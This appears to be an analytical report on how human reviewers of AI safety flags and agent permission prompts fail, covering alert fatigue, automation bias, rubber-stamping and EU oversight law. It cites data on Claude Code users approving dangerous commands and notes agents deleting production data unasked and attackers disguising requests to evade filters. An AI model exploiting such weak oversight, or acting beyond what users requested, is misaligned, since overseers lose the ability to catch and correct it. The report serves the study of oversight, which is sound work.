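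Boredom may connect the low-prevalence effect with the vigilance decrement. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether participants had been thinking about something else. Once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to the prediction of misses. The researchers don't attribute the whole effect to mind wandering. Some participants may also have reported it because they sensed an error, since Fleck and Mitroff's participants often knew without feedback that they had just made a mistake.

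People are also more likely to miss a particular type of target when that type is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players searched simulated luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to recognise. If the pattern holds for safety review, a reviewer who often sees conversations about self-harm and almost never sees one about biological weapons would be more likely to miss the weapons case, where a miss would do more harm.

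### Learned distrust of an alarm

The low-prevalence effect occurs even without an alarm. When there is an alarm, people also judge how reliable it is, and they may stop responding if it is usually wrong. This is the cry-wolf effect, the subject of a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. In later experiments by James Bliss and colleagues, people tended to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. This is a poor strategy when people can't tell the alarms apart, because if the chance of a serious problem justifies checking one alarm, it justifies checking them all.

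Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which went out of its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. Some students had no help, and others had an automated aid that announced these faults aloud. One version of the aid was always right. A second announced all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms, and a third gave no false alarms but announced only eight faults.

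| Automated aid | Students' sensitivity (*d′*) | Seconds to respond when the aid announced a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 (no announcement) |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.37 |

The aid with many false alarms had perfect recall, yet the students who used it were less accurate than those with no aid. They were also slower, probably because they checked the gauge before acting. They missed few real faults, responding to 93% of the aid's true alarms, but they wrongly accepted 35% of its false ones. Those wrong acceptances account for most of the fall in sensitivity, and they look more like over-trust in machines than distrust.

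Only 44% of that aid's alarms were false, compared with 99% of filter A's flags. Hospital alerts are closer to the conditions of safety review, but the evidence from them is mixed. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) summarises research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts in prescribing software. In one hospital system, override rates fell after irrelevant alerts were removed, but an influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, counted 30 studies in which alerts had mainly negative effects, 14 with positive effects and four with mixed ones. Some nurses had switched alarms off because they had been unable to keep up with them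 in the past.

Override rates are a weak measure of the cry-wolf effect, because a clinician who overrides a useless alert has made the right decision. Surveys about fatigue could also miss the effect, because staff who completely distrust the alerts may report no fatigue. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), for example, reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because staff did not rely on them.

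### Too little time for each item

Overload should reduce sensitivity, because a reviewer who reads less of a conversation has less evidence to judge it by. The National Academies report that people detect targets more slowly and less accurately when items arrive faster, even if the proportion of targets stays the same. In a simple model where every part of a transcript adds independent evidence, *d′* grows with the square root of the amount read. Reading half of each transcript would lower *d′* from 2.9 to 2.1. If the reviewer still wrongly confirmed 5% of harmless conversations, they would recognise 66% of harmful ones, down from 90%. Real transcripts don't spread evidence so evenly, and the loss could be much larger if the only harmful passage comes near the end.

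Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians disregard alerts because of overload or because of desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect through repeated exposure. They analysed the records of 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder with each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference.

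The researchers also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance, which is evidence against desensitisation. In an earlier study, however, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell steadily from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

These results do not rule out an effect of workload on safety reviewers. A clinician with many visits in a year may work longer weeks and have as much time for each patient as anyone else. The records also show whether clinicians accepted a reminder, but not whether they should have. The effect of repeated reminders, which Ancker and colleagues treated as a source of overload, could equally be learned distrust. A clinician who had good reason to reject a reminder in March will probably reject it again in June. The drug alerts could not settle the matter, because clinicians accepted fewer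 than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

### One harmful flag in 106

A reviewer of filter A's output judges 90 flagged items a day. On average, fewer than one of them is harmful, and on about 43% of days none are.

The low-prevalence effect depends on how rare harm is among the items people review, so the relevant figure is the filter's precision rather than the much lower prevalence in the service's traffic. Filter A's precision of 0.94% is close to the 1% prevalence in Wolfe's experiment. If reviewers missed 30% of harmful items, as in that experiment, they would overlook 28 or 29 of the 95 that filter A flags each day. The filter and reviewers together would then catch 66.5% of all harmful conversations, although the filter's recall is 95%. With the 10% miss rate that Fleck and Mitroff found after corrections, they would catch 85.5%. The higher figure seems more plausible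 for a reviewer who has four minutes and can reopen a case, but nobody has established either miss rate for safety review. Because the effect comes from a shift in the reviewers' criterion, they should wrongly confirm very few harmless items even as they miss more harmful ones.

If declining attention is the main problem, misses should increase during each stretch of work and fall again after a break. The pattern would probably be weaker than the one Mackworth found, since a reviewer judges only seven or eight flags in half an hour and each flag stays until the reviewer answers it. But a reviewer can still scroll through a transcript without taking it in. Each reviewer gets only about four harmful flags a week, too few to show the pattern, so the company would have to pool results from the whole team.

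Learned distrust would have a more extreme effect, because a reviewer who matched effort to the filter's reliability would properly read only about one flag in 106, or less than one a day. The company requires a verdict on every flag, so the reviewer would dismiss the rest very quickly. Distrust is hard to distinguish from the low-prevalence effect because low precision causes both. One test would be to mix flags from a precise filter and an imprecise one in the same queue, label each flag with its source, and include equally difficult harmful items from each. If reviewers missed more of the harmful items labelled as coming from the imprecise filter, the cause would be distrust of that filter and not the overall rarity of harm.

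If four minutes a flag is enough and reviewers really have it, overload should not cause extra misses. If the company had 56 reviewers instead of 112 for the same queue, each would have two minutes a flag. Their sensitivity would fall, so at any given rate of wrong confirmations they would miss more harmful conversations. Hiring the other 56 would restore the four minutes, but 105 of every 106 flags would still be harmless, so reviewers would have as much reason as before to expect a harmless flag and to distrust the filter.

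## Automation bias in people who review AI flags

A reviewer who distrusts a filter's flags may still trust other information on the same screen, such as a confidence score or a language model's summary. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking the evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output, such as a mistaken recommendation to ban a user. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

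### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both errors with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the averages per student:

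| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed, of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. The researchers counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it. This makes both groups look more alert than they were, but it cannot explain the gap between them.

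The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% on average when it was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough reason to shut down an engine.

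A related problem is complacency, or monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and it appears when other tasks compete with the monitoring. A security analyst who handles Anthropic's Safety Cases between other alerts fits this condition better than a reviewer with a single queue.

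Skitka reports a second experiment in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Neither omission nor commission errors became detectably less common when the screen showed the word "Verify" beside each instruction, when the researchers told students that they must verify, or when a second student helped to monitor. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so the pairs were not a full test of double review. Teaching students about both types of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omissions unchanged.

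### Compliance and reliance

These results seem to contradict the cry-wolf effect, in which people trust an alarm too little. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer offered a way to reconcile them by distinguishing compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it doesn't. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, and misses mainly weaken reliance. A high-recall filter produces many false alarms and few misses, so it should lead people to doubt its flags while trusting that unflagged items are safe.

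Both habits fit the record of filter A, the invented filter with 95% recall. About 99% of its flags are harmless, and only five of the 989,906 conversations it leaves unflagged each day are harmful. But the two responses are not fully independent. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms also made students less willing to rely on the aid when it gave no alarm. Those students could check the gauge themselves, whereas a reviewer who receives only flagged items cannot check the unflagged ones.

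A review screen may also combine outputs from several systems, and people can trust one while doubting another. A reviewer of filter A's queue might open a long conversation that was flagged without explanation. Because the last 80 flags were harmless, the reviewer skims the first few messages and dismisses this one. The reviewer has complied too little with the flag and missed the user's request for help with a weapon near the end.

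An hour later, the same reviewer opens a flag with a language model's summary. According to the summary, the user has been building ransomware over three sessions, and the model recommends a ban with high confidence. The reviewer confirms the ban without opening the transcript, which would have shown a lecturer preparing a class on computer security. This is a commission error. The reviewer has learned to doubt flags without summaries, but trusts this one because the summary is specific and fluent and earlier summaries were mostly right.

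On the same day, a harmful conversation scores just below the threshold and nobody reads it. This is an omission error, but blaming the reviewer would be unfair, because they would have to read about 198,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one harmful one. Alberdi et al (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" for such errors because it can lead organisations to the wrong remedy, such as more training. The company would do better to search unflagged traffic where harm is more likely, such as just below the threshold or in other conversations from banned accounts. Without such searches, it may not notice that the filter's recall is lower than it believes.

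Omissions can also happen within a flagged item. If a summary covers a user's questions about self-harm but leaves out a later question about poisoning someone else, a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss the threat.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Trials with doctors are among the best evidence on how people check a language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

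Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty advice, it would average about 28 points in each. The physicians who received faulty advice also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

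The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it is worse. Correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without help.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures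 were 80% and 20%.

Some people who agree with a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors carried out 260 simulated consultations, some with an AI assistant's suggestions on screen and some with the assistant running hidden in the background. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they did not. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have occurred anyway, and the remaining 17 points could be due to chance. A conversation that misleads a safety model may likewise be ambiguous enough to mislead an unaided reviewer, so a high rate of agreement with wrong verdicts is weak evidence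 of automation bias unless it is compared with how often unaided reviewers make the same mistakes.

### Explanations and bare evidence

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, a Google DeepMind paper, warns that a human rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how much the form of help matters. They asked online workers to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already judged them, and the main comparison used the 280 sentences where it was least confident and was right about 60% of the time. Nine groups of workers saw different versions of the fact-checker's output, and a tenth worked unaided.

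Only the version that showed search results and quotations from web pages, with no reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. When the AI was right, workers with this evidence judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than unaided workers. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people, even without the reasoning. Showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because workers ignored them.

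In a later round, when the pool of workers had more practice, evidence no longer produced a significant improvement. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were when working alone. A company that tests a review screen on new staff could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about experienced staff.

Explanations did better in a newer trial. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version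 30% of the time and the brief version 31%. They followed the top answer 80% of the time when GPT-4 instead listed five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification.

Some of the benefit came from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it answered briefly. The step-by-step version still did better after adjustment for accuracy, but not in a stricter comparison limited to cases where all versions were right or all were wrong. The rates for following wrong advice are also based on few cases, since each version was wrong in only four to seven of the 20.

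The results of the two experiments may differ because of who did the checking. The radiologists averaged nearly 14 years of experience and could compare each step of the reasoning with the image. The online workers had no special training in fact-checking, and they saw the sentences on which the AI was weakest. An explanation probably helps most when the reviewer has both the knowledge and the evidence to test it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify. It is therefore a drawback that an analyst must fetch the transcript separately to check one of Anthropic's Safety Cases.

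Safety teams can apply these findings to each part of a review screen. They can use a score to order the queue without showing it beside the item, where it might anchor the reviewer's judgement. A summary can quote the conversation word for word and link each quotation to its place in the transcript, so reviewers can check a statement with one click. Reviewers would still need to read beyond the quotations, since the model may have selected the wrong ones.

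A recommended verdict is riskier, because a reviewer can accept it without reading anything else. The system could show it only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement, which reduced over-reliance in earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues. But Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) caution in *ContextBuddy* that delaying advice can lead people to use it too little, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust AI.

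Singh and colleagues built a tool that helps people classify alerts about possible network attacks. It selects relevant data and shows evidence for and against each type of attack, but doesn't give a verdict. Thirteen people without security expertise were 21.1% more accurate and took 24% less time with the tool than when working unaided. This improvement could have come from the choice of data rather than the lack of a verdict. The time saving is still encouraging, since reading more evidence could easily have slowed people down.

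### Average accuracy when harm is rare

People often defend summaries and recommended verdicts by arguing that they improve accuracy on average, even after counting the errors they cause. In the flight simulator, students with the aid did better across all 100 events. The Spanish doctors included the correct diagnosis among their answers in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, though one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. However, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 physicians, access to a language model brought no significant improvement over conventional resources.

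An improvement in reviewers' average accuracy can hide a drop in the share of harmful items they catch. When one flag in 106 is harmful, a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 99% of the time. Suppose that filter A's reviewers, working without recommendations, recognise 80% of harmful items and wrongly confirm 5% of harmless ones. The company then adds a recommended verdict that is good at clearing harmless items but misses some harmful ones. Reviewers follow it, and they now recognise 60% of harmful items and wrongly confirm 1% of harmless ones.

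| Per day | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items recognised, of 95 | 76 | 57 |
| Harmless items wrongly confirmed, of 9,999 | 500 | 100 |
| Correct verdicts | 94.9% | 98.6% |

The recommendations prevent 400 wrong confirmations a day, but reviewers miss 19 more harmful items. They are worthwhile only if a miss does less than about 21 times as much harm as a wrong confirmation. That may be true for minor policy breaches, but not for help with a biological weapon. A different aid might improve both rates, so a company needs to measure each rate separately before it adopts an aid.

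If the AI is better than people, the company could also remove the reviewers. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. The fact-checking results show that this depends on how the work is divided. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, but accuracy rose to 91.3% when it decided the cases where it was confident and people with evidence decided the rest by majority vote.

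That division worked because the AI was usually right when it was confident. But attackers disguise harmful requests as harmless ones to get past safety filters. If a disguise makes the AI confident that a request is harmless, no person reviews it.

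## Rubber-stamping and how to tell it from justified approval

Rubber-stamping means approving or confirming an item without examining it in a way that could have changed the decision. In a review queue, it usually means dismissing flags, which approves the flagged conversations as harmless. Users of a coding agent rubber-stamp when they let commands run unread, and officials do so when they sign whatever penalty a computer recommends.

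Rubber-stamping is defined by how a reviewer reaches a decision, so neither a high approval rate nor a correct verdict is enough to tell whether it occurred. A reviewer who reads every flag from filter A and dismisses 99% of them is doing the job properly, since about 99% are harmless. A second reviewer who dismisses all of them unread reaches the same verdict on almost every item, but would also dismiss a request for help with a nerve agent. Identifying rubber-stamping therefore requires knowing what the reviewer would have decided if the item had been harmful.

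Developers sometimes have good reason to approve permission prompts without reading them. If one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes ten seconds, a developer would spend about 278 hours reading for each dangerous command. That is worth doing if the command could wipe out a company's customer records, but not if someone could undo the damage in a morning. Even if a developer's decision to stop reading is sensible, the prompts then protect nobody, so the company that built the agent should not count them as a safeguard.

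### Approval rates, timing and test items

Reviewers who work very differently can have the same approval rate. Suppose an agent shows 10,000 permission prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands. One user reads the prompts, and another refuses 3% of them at random.

| | User who reads | User who refuses at random (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused, of 10 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Harmless commands refused, of 9,990 | 291 | 299.7 |
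| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 3% |

If we know roughly how common dangerous prompts are, the approval rate limits the share of them that users could have caught. If 5% of prompts were dangerous and users refused only 3% of all prompts, they must have missed at least two-fifths of the dangerous ones. But if only 0.1% were dangerous, users with the same approval rate might have caught all of them or none.

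Decision time is better evidence of rubber-stamping than of careful review. If a decision takes less time than anyone would need to read the item, the reviewer cannot have examined it. A longer time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the case open while answering email. Some quick decisions are also justified, such as when a reviewer recognises an image they have already seen many times.

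A company can also compare approval rates for different types of item. If people approve risky and routine items equally often, they are probably not reading them. If the rates differ, people are responding to some difference between the items, but it may be length or format rather than danger. One type may also deserve refusal more often than another.

None of these measures includes the number of harmful items that reviewers saw, which is the denominator of the reviewer detection rate. A company can estimate the rate with seeded test items, which are known harmful items that it places in the review stream. If reviewers recognise 60 of 100, the estimated detection rate is 60%. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends a version of this in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It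 advises institutions to inject simulated anomalies regularly and record how accurately and quickly operators respond, as long as the test doesn't disrupt their work or affect the public.

Seeded items can also give misleading results. A reviewer who calls everything harmful will catch them all, so the company also needs to know how often reviewers wrongly confirm harmless items. Seeded items must be about as hard to recognise as real harmful items, and they must be rare, because frequent ones would make harm seem common and weaken the low-prevalence effect the company is trying to measure. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded items, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so it takes a long time to judge one reviewer, though much less to judge a team.

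### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic wrote that this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 it made auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user judges each action, the default on several subscription plans. It published its data on the old prompts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

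Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many were clicking by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But users rejected 39% of the work plans Claude presented, which shows that they do read and refuse some of its proposals. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users should have refused more commands, because people reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

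The 97% approval rate also excludes actions that users had told Claude to stop asking about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Such rules remove many of the commands that a user would always approve, so the remaining prompts should include a higher share of questionable commands, which makes the 97% somewhat more worrying. But the people who still see prompts may be the more careful users.

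Anthropic also tested detection directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

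Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using them as a second check after the classifier would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, like ordinary users, they were more than four times as likely to stop a dangerous command as a harmless one, so at least some were reading the commands. Their sensitivity, *d′*, would be about 0.8, compared with 2.9 for the competent reviewer in the earlier example.

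Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, slightly above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse. Fatigue or growing habit may explain this decline, but the decline accounts for few of the misses, since testers missed about 83% even early in a session. If they had kept up the early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, reducing misses by 4%, from 910 to 874. Even after 50 or more prompts, the early rate would have prevented only about one miss in eight.

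Accumulated load within a session therefore explains only a small part of the failure. These figures may understate its effect somewhat, because testers can form a habit of approving within the first few prompts, and some may have brought one from their own work with coding agents. Most of the misses need another explanation. Testers may have ignored the prompt, read it without recognising the danger, or assumed that Claude would not propose anything harmful. The published results cannot distinguish between these possibilities, which matters because a clearer prompt might help someone who misunderstood the command but not someone who never read it.

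### How far the tester study can be trusted

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the classifier the default, and customers can leave Claude working for longer if nobody has to approve each step. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which removes some room for bias, but Anthropic has not published the list of dangerous commands, so others cannot judge how clear the danger was. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, finds it easy to believe that people approve prompts carelessly. He wants more independent confirmation of a separate claim in the announcement, that the classifier resists instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

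It is also unclear how much the participants knew about programming. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its text, but as "paid developers" in the caption on its chart, which Willison reproduces. If some were not developers, part of the failure was due to a lack of knowledge that working programmers have.

The artificial setting is a bigger problem. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed it. Someone who guards an employer's database carefully might reasonably approve anything there. The 13.6% detection rate is therefore probably too low for people working on their own projects, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. Only a very large error would change the conclusion, since users would still miss 59% of dangerous commands if real stakes tripled the detection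 rate.

The evidence for a decline during sessions is weaker than the evidence for the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. If testers reached 50 prompts because they clicked through quickly, the late group would have contained more careless people from the start, and the number of prompts might have had no effect. A better test would fix the number of prompts in each session and place the dangerous command at random among them.

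Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier.

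This comparison is observational, because users chose how to work. Some may keep manual approval for their riskiest projects, which would raise the rate of harm however well they reviewed each command. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag each kind of session. For example, 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 sessions with the classifier might each include six seriously harmful ones. If the safety systems caught all the harmful sessions but flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 classifier sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two ways of working were equally dangerous. There is no evidence that this happened, but Anthropic could rule it out by publishing rates for all sessions. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the harmful actions users approved at a prompt, and users' standing rules may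 have let some through unseen.

### Claim reviews at Cigna

An auditor can detect rubber-stamping without seeded test items when reviewers never see the evidence. In 2023 the American news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at the health insurer Cigna reviewed claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a program called PXDX checked each test or procedure against a list of the diagnoses for which the company would cover it. Doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

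At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told the reporters that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. According to former employees, the doctors who signed the denials saw no patient records, so nothing in a patient's file could have changed the decision.

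According to the reporters, Cigna designed the process to work without review, so fatigue and habit had little to do with the rubber-stamping. They also report that the company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they were clearing cases.

We can't tell from the speed of the reviews how many denials were wrong, and some of the claims may well not have been covered. At least one denial was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed over a $350 vitamin D test, and seven months after the test an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PXDX denial, so a small number of successful appeals would not be good evidence that the denials were right.

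Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Maryland's insurance regulator, relying on a reporter's description, said doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have trouble complying with state law. The Hospitalist reported that two members of Cigna health plans later sued the company in California over the same reviews.

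### What European rules require

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), quotes European guidelines of February 2018 under which an organisation cannot avoid this rule by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies the computer's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

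These guidelines concern the reviewer's influence on the result and set no maximum rate of agreement with the computer. The Dutch authority's guidance of July 2025 also requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Cigna's reviews, as the former employees described them, would fail both tests.

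Article 22 covers only part of what safety reviewers do. It might apply to a ban that cost a user their livelihood. But it protects the person the decision is about, so it doesn't protect the victim of a user whose harmful conversation a reviewer wrongly dismissed.

EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight as meaningful only if it improves decisions, though it does not offer this as a legal interpretation. When an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The EDPS also asks organisations to give reviewers enough time and real freedom to disagree. One of its examples is a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Job centre staff could override the result, but they had excessive workloads, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A low override rate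 in such an office would reflect the managers' instructions as much as the staff's opinion of the algorithm.

The 2026 checklist is more specific about workload, with questions on whether operators have a maximum quota for each shift and are free of other tasks while they review. Its suggested metrics include how many errors operators detect and how often they override the system. The override rate has the same weakness as the approval rate, so the share of injected anomalies that operators detect is more useful. EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment aid, not a compliance test.

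*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

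Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision and no detection rate that overseers must reach. Knowing about automation bias also offers little protection, since teaching students about it did not reduce their omission errors in the flight simulator.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly. Most chatbot safety filters and coding agents' permission prompts will probably fall outside both groups.

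### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies. They rely on overseers to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and Green concludes from existing research that people are generally unable to do so. He also argues that calling for "meaningful" oversight does not help when a policy leaves the word undefined.

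Some guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is effectively automated. Staff could satisfy such a rule by overriding a few correct outputs, which would make the decisions worse. Green worries more that requiring human oversight creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its errors, and the agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility when that person fails.

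Workload makes the task even harder. In remarks quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review. Legal scholars writing for Verfassungsblog (2025) share his doubts and add that people may be unwilling as well as unable to question a complex system.

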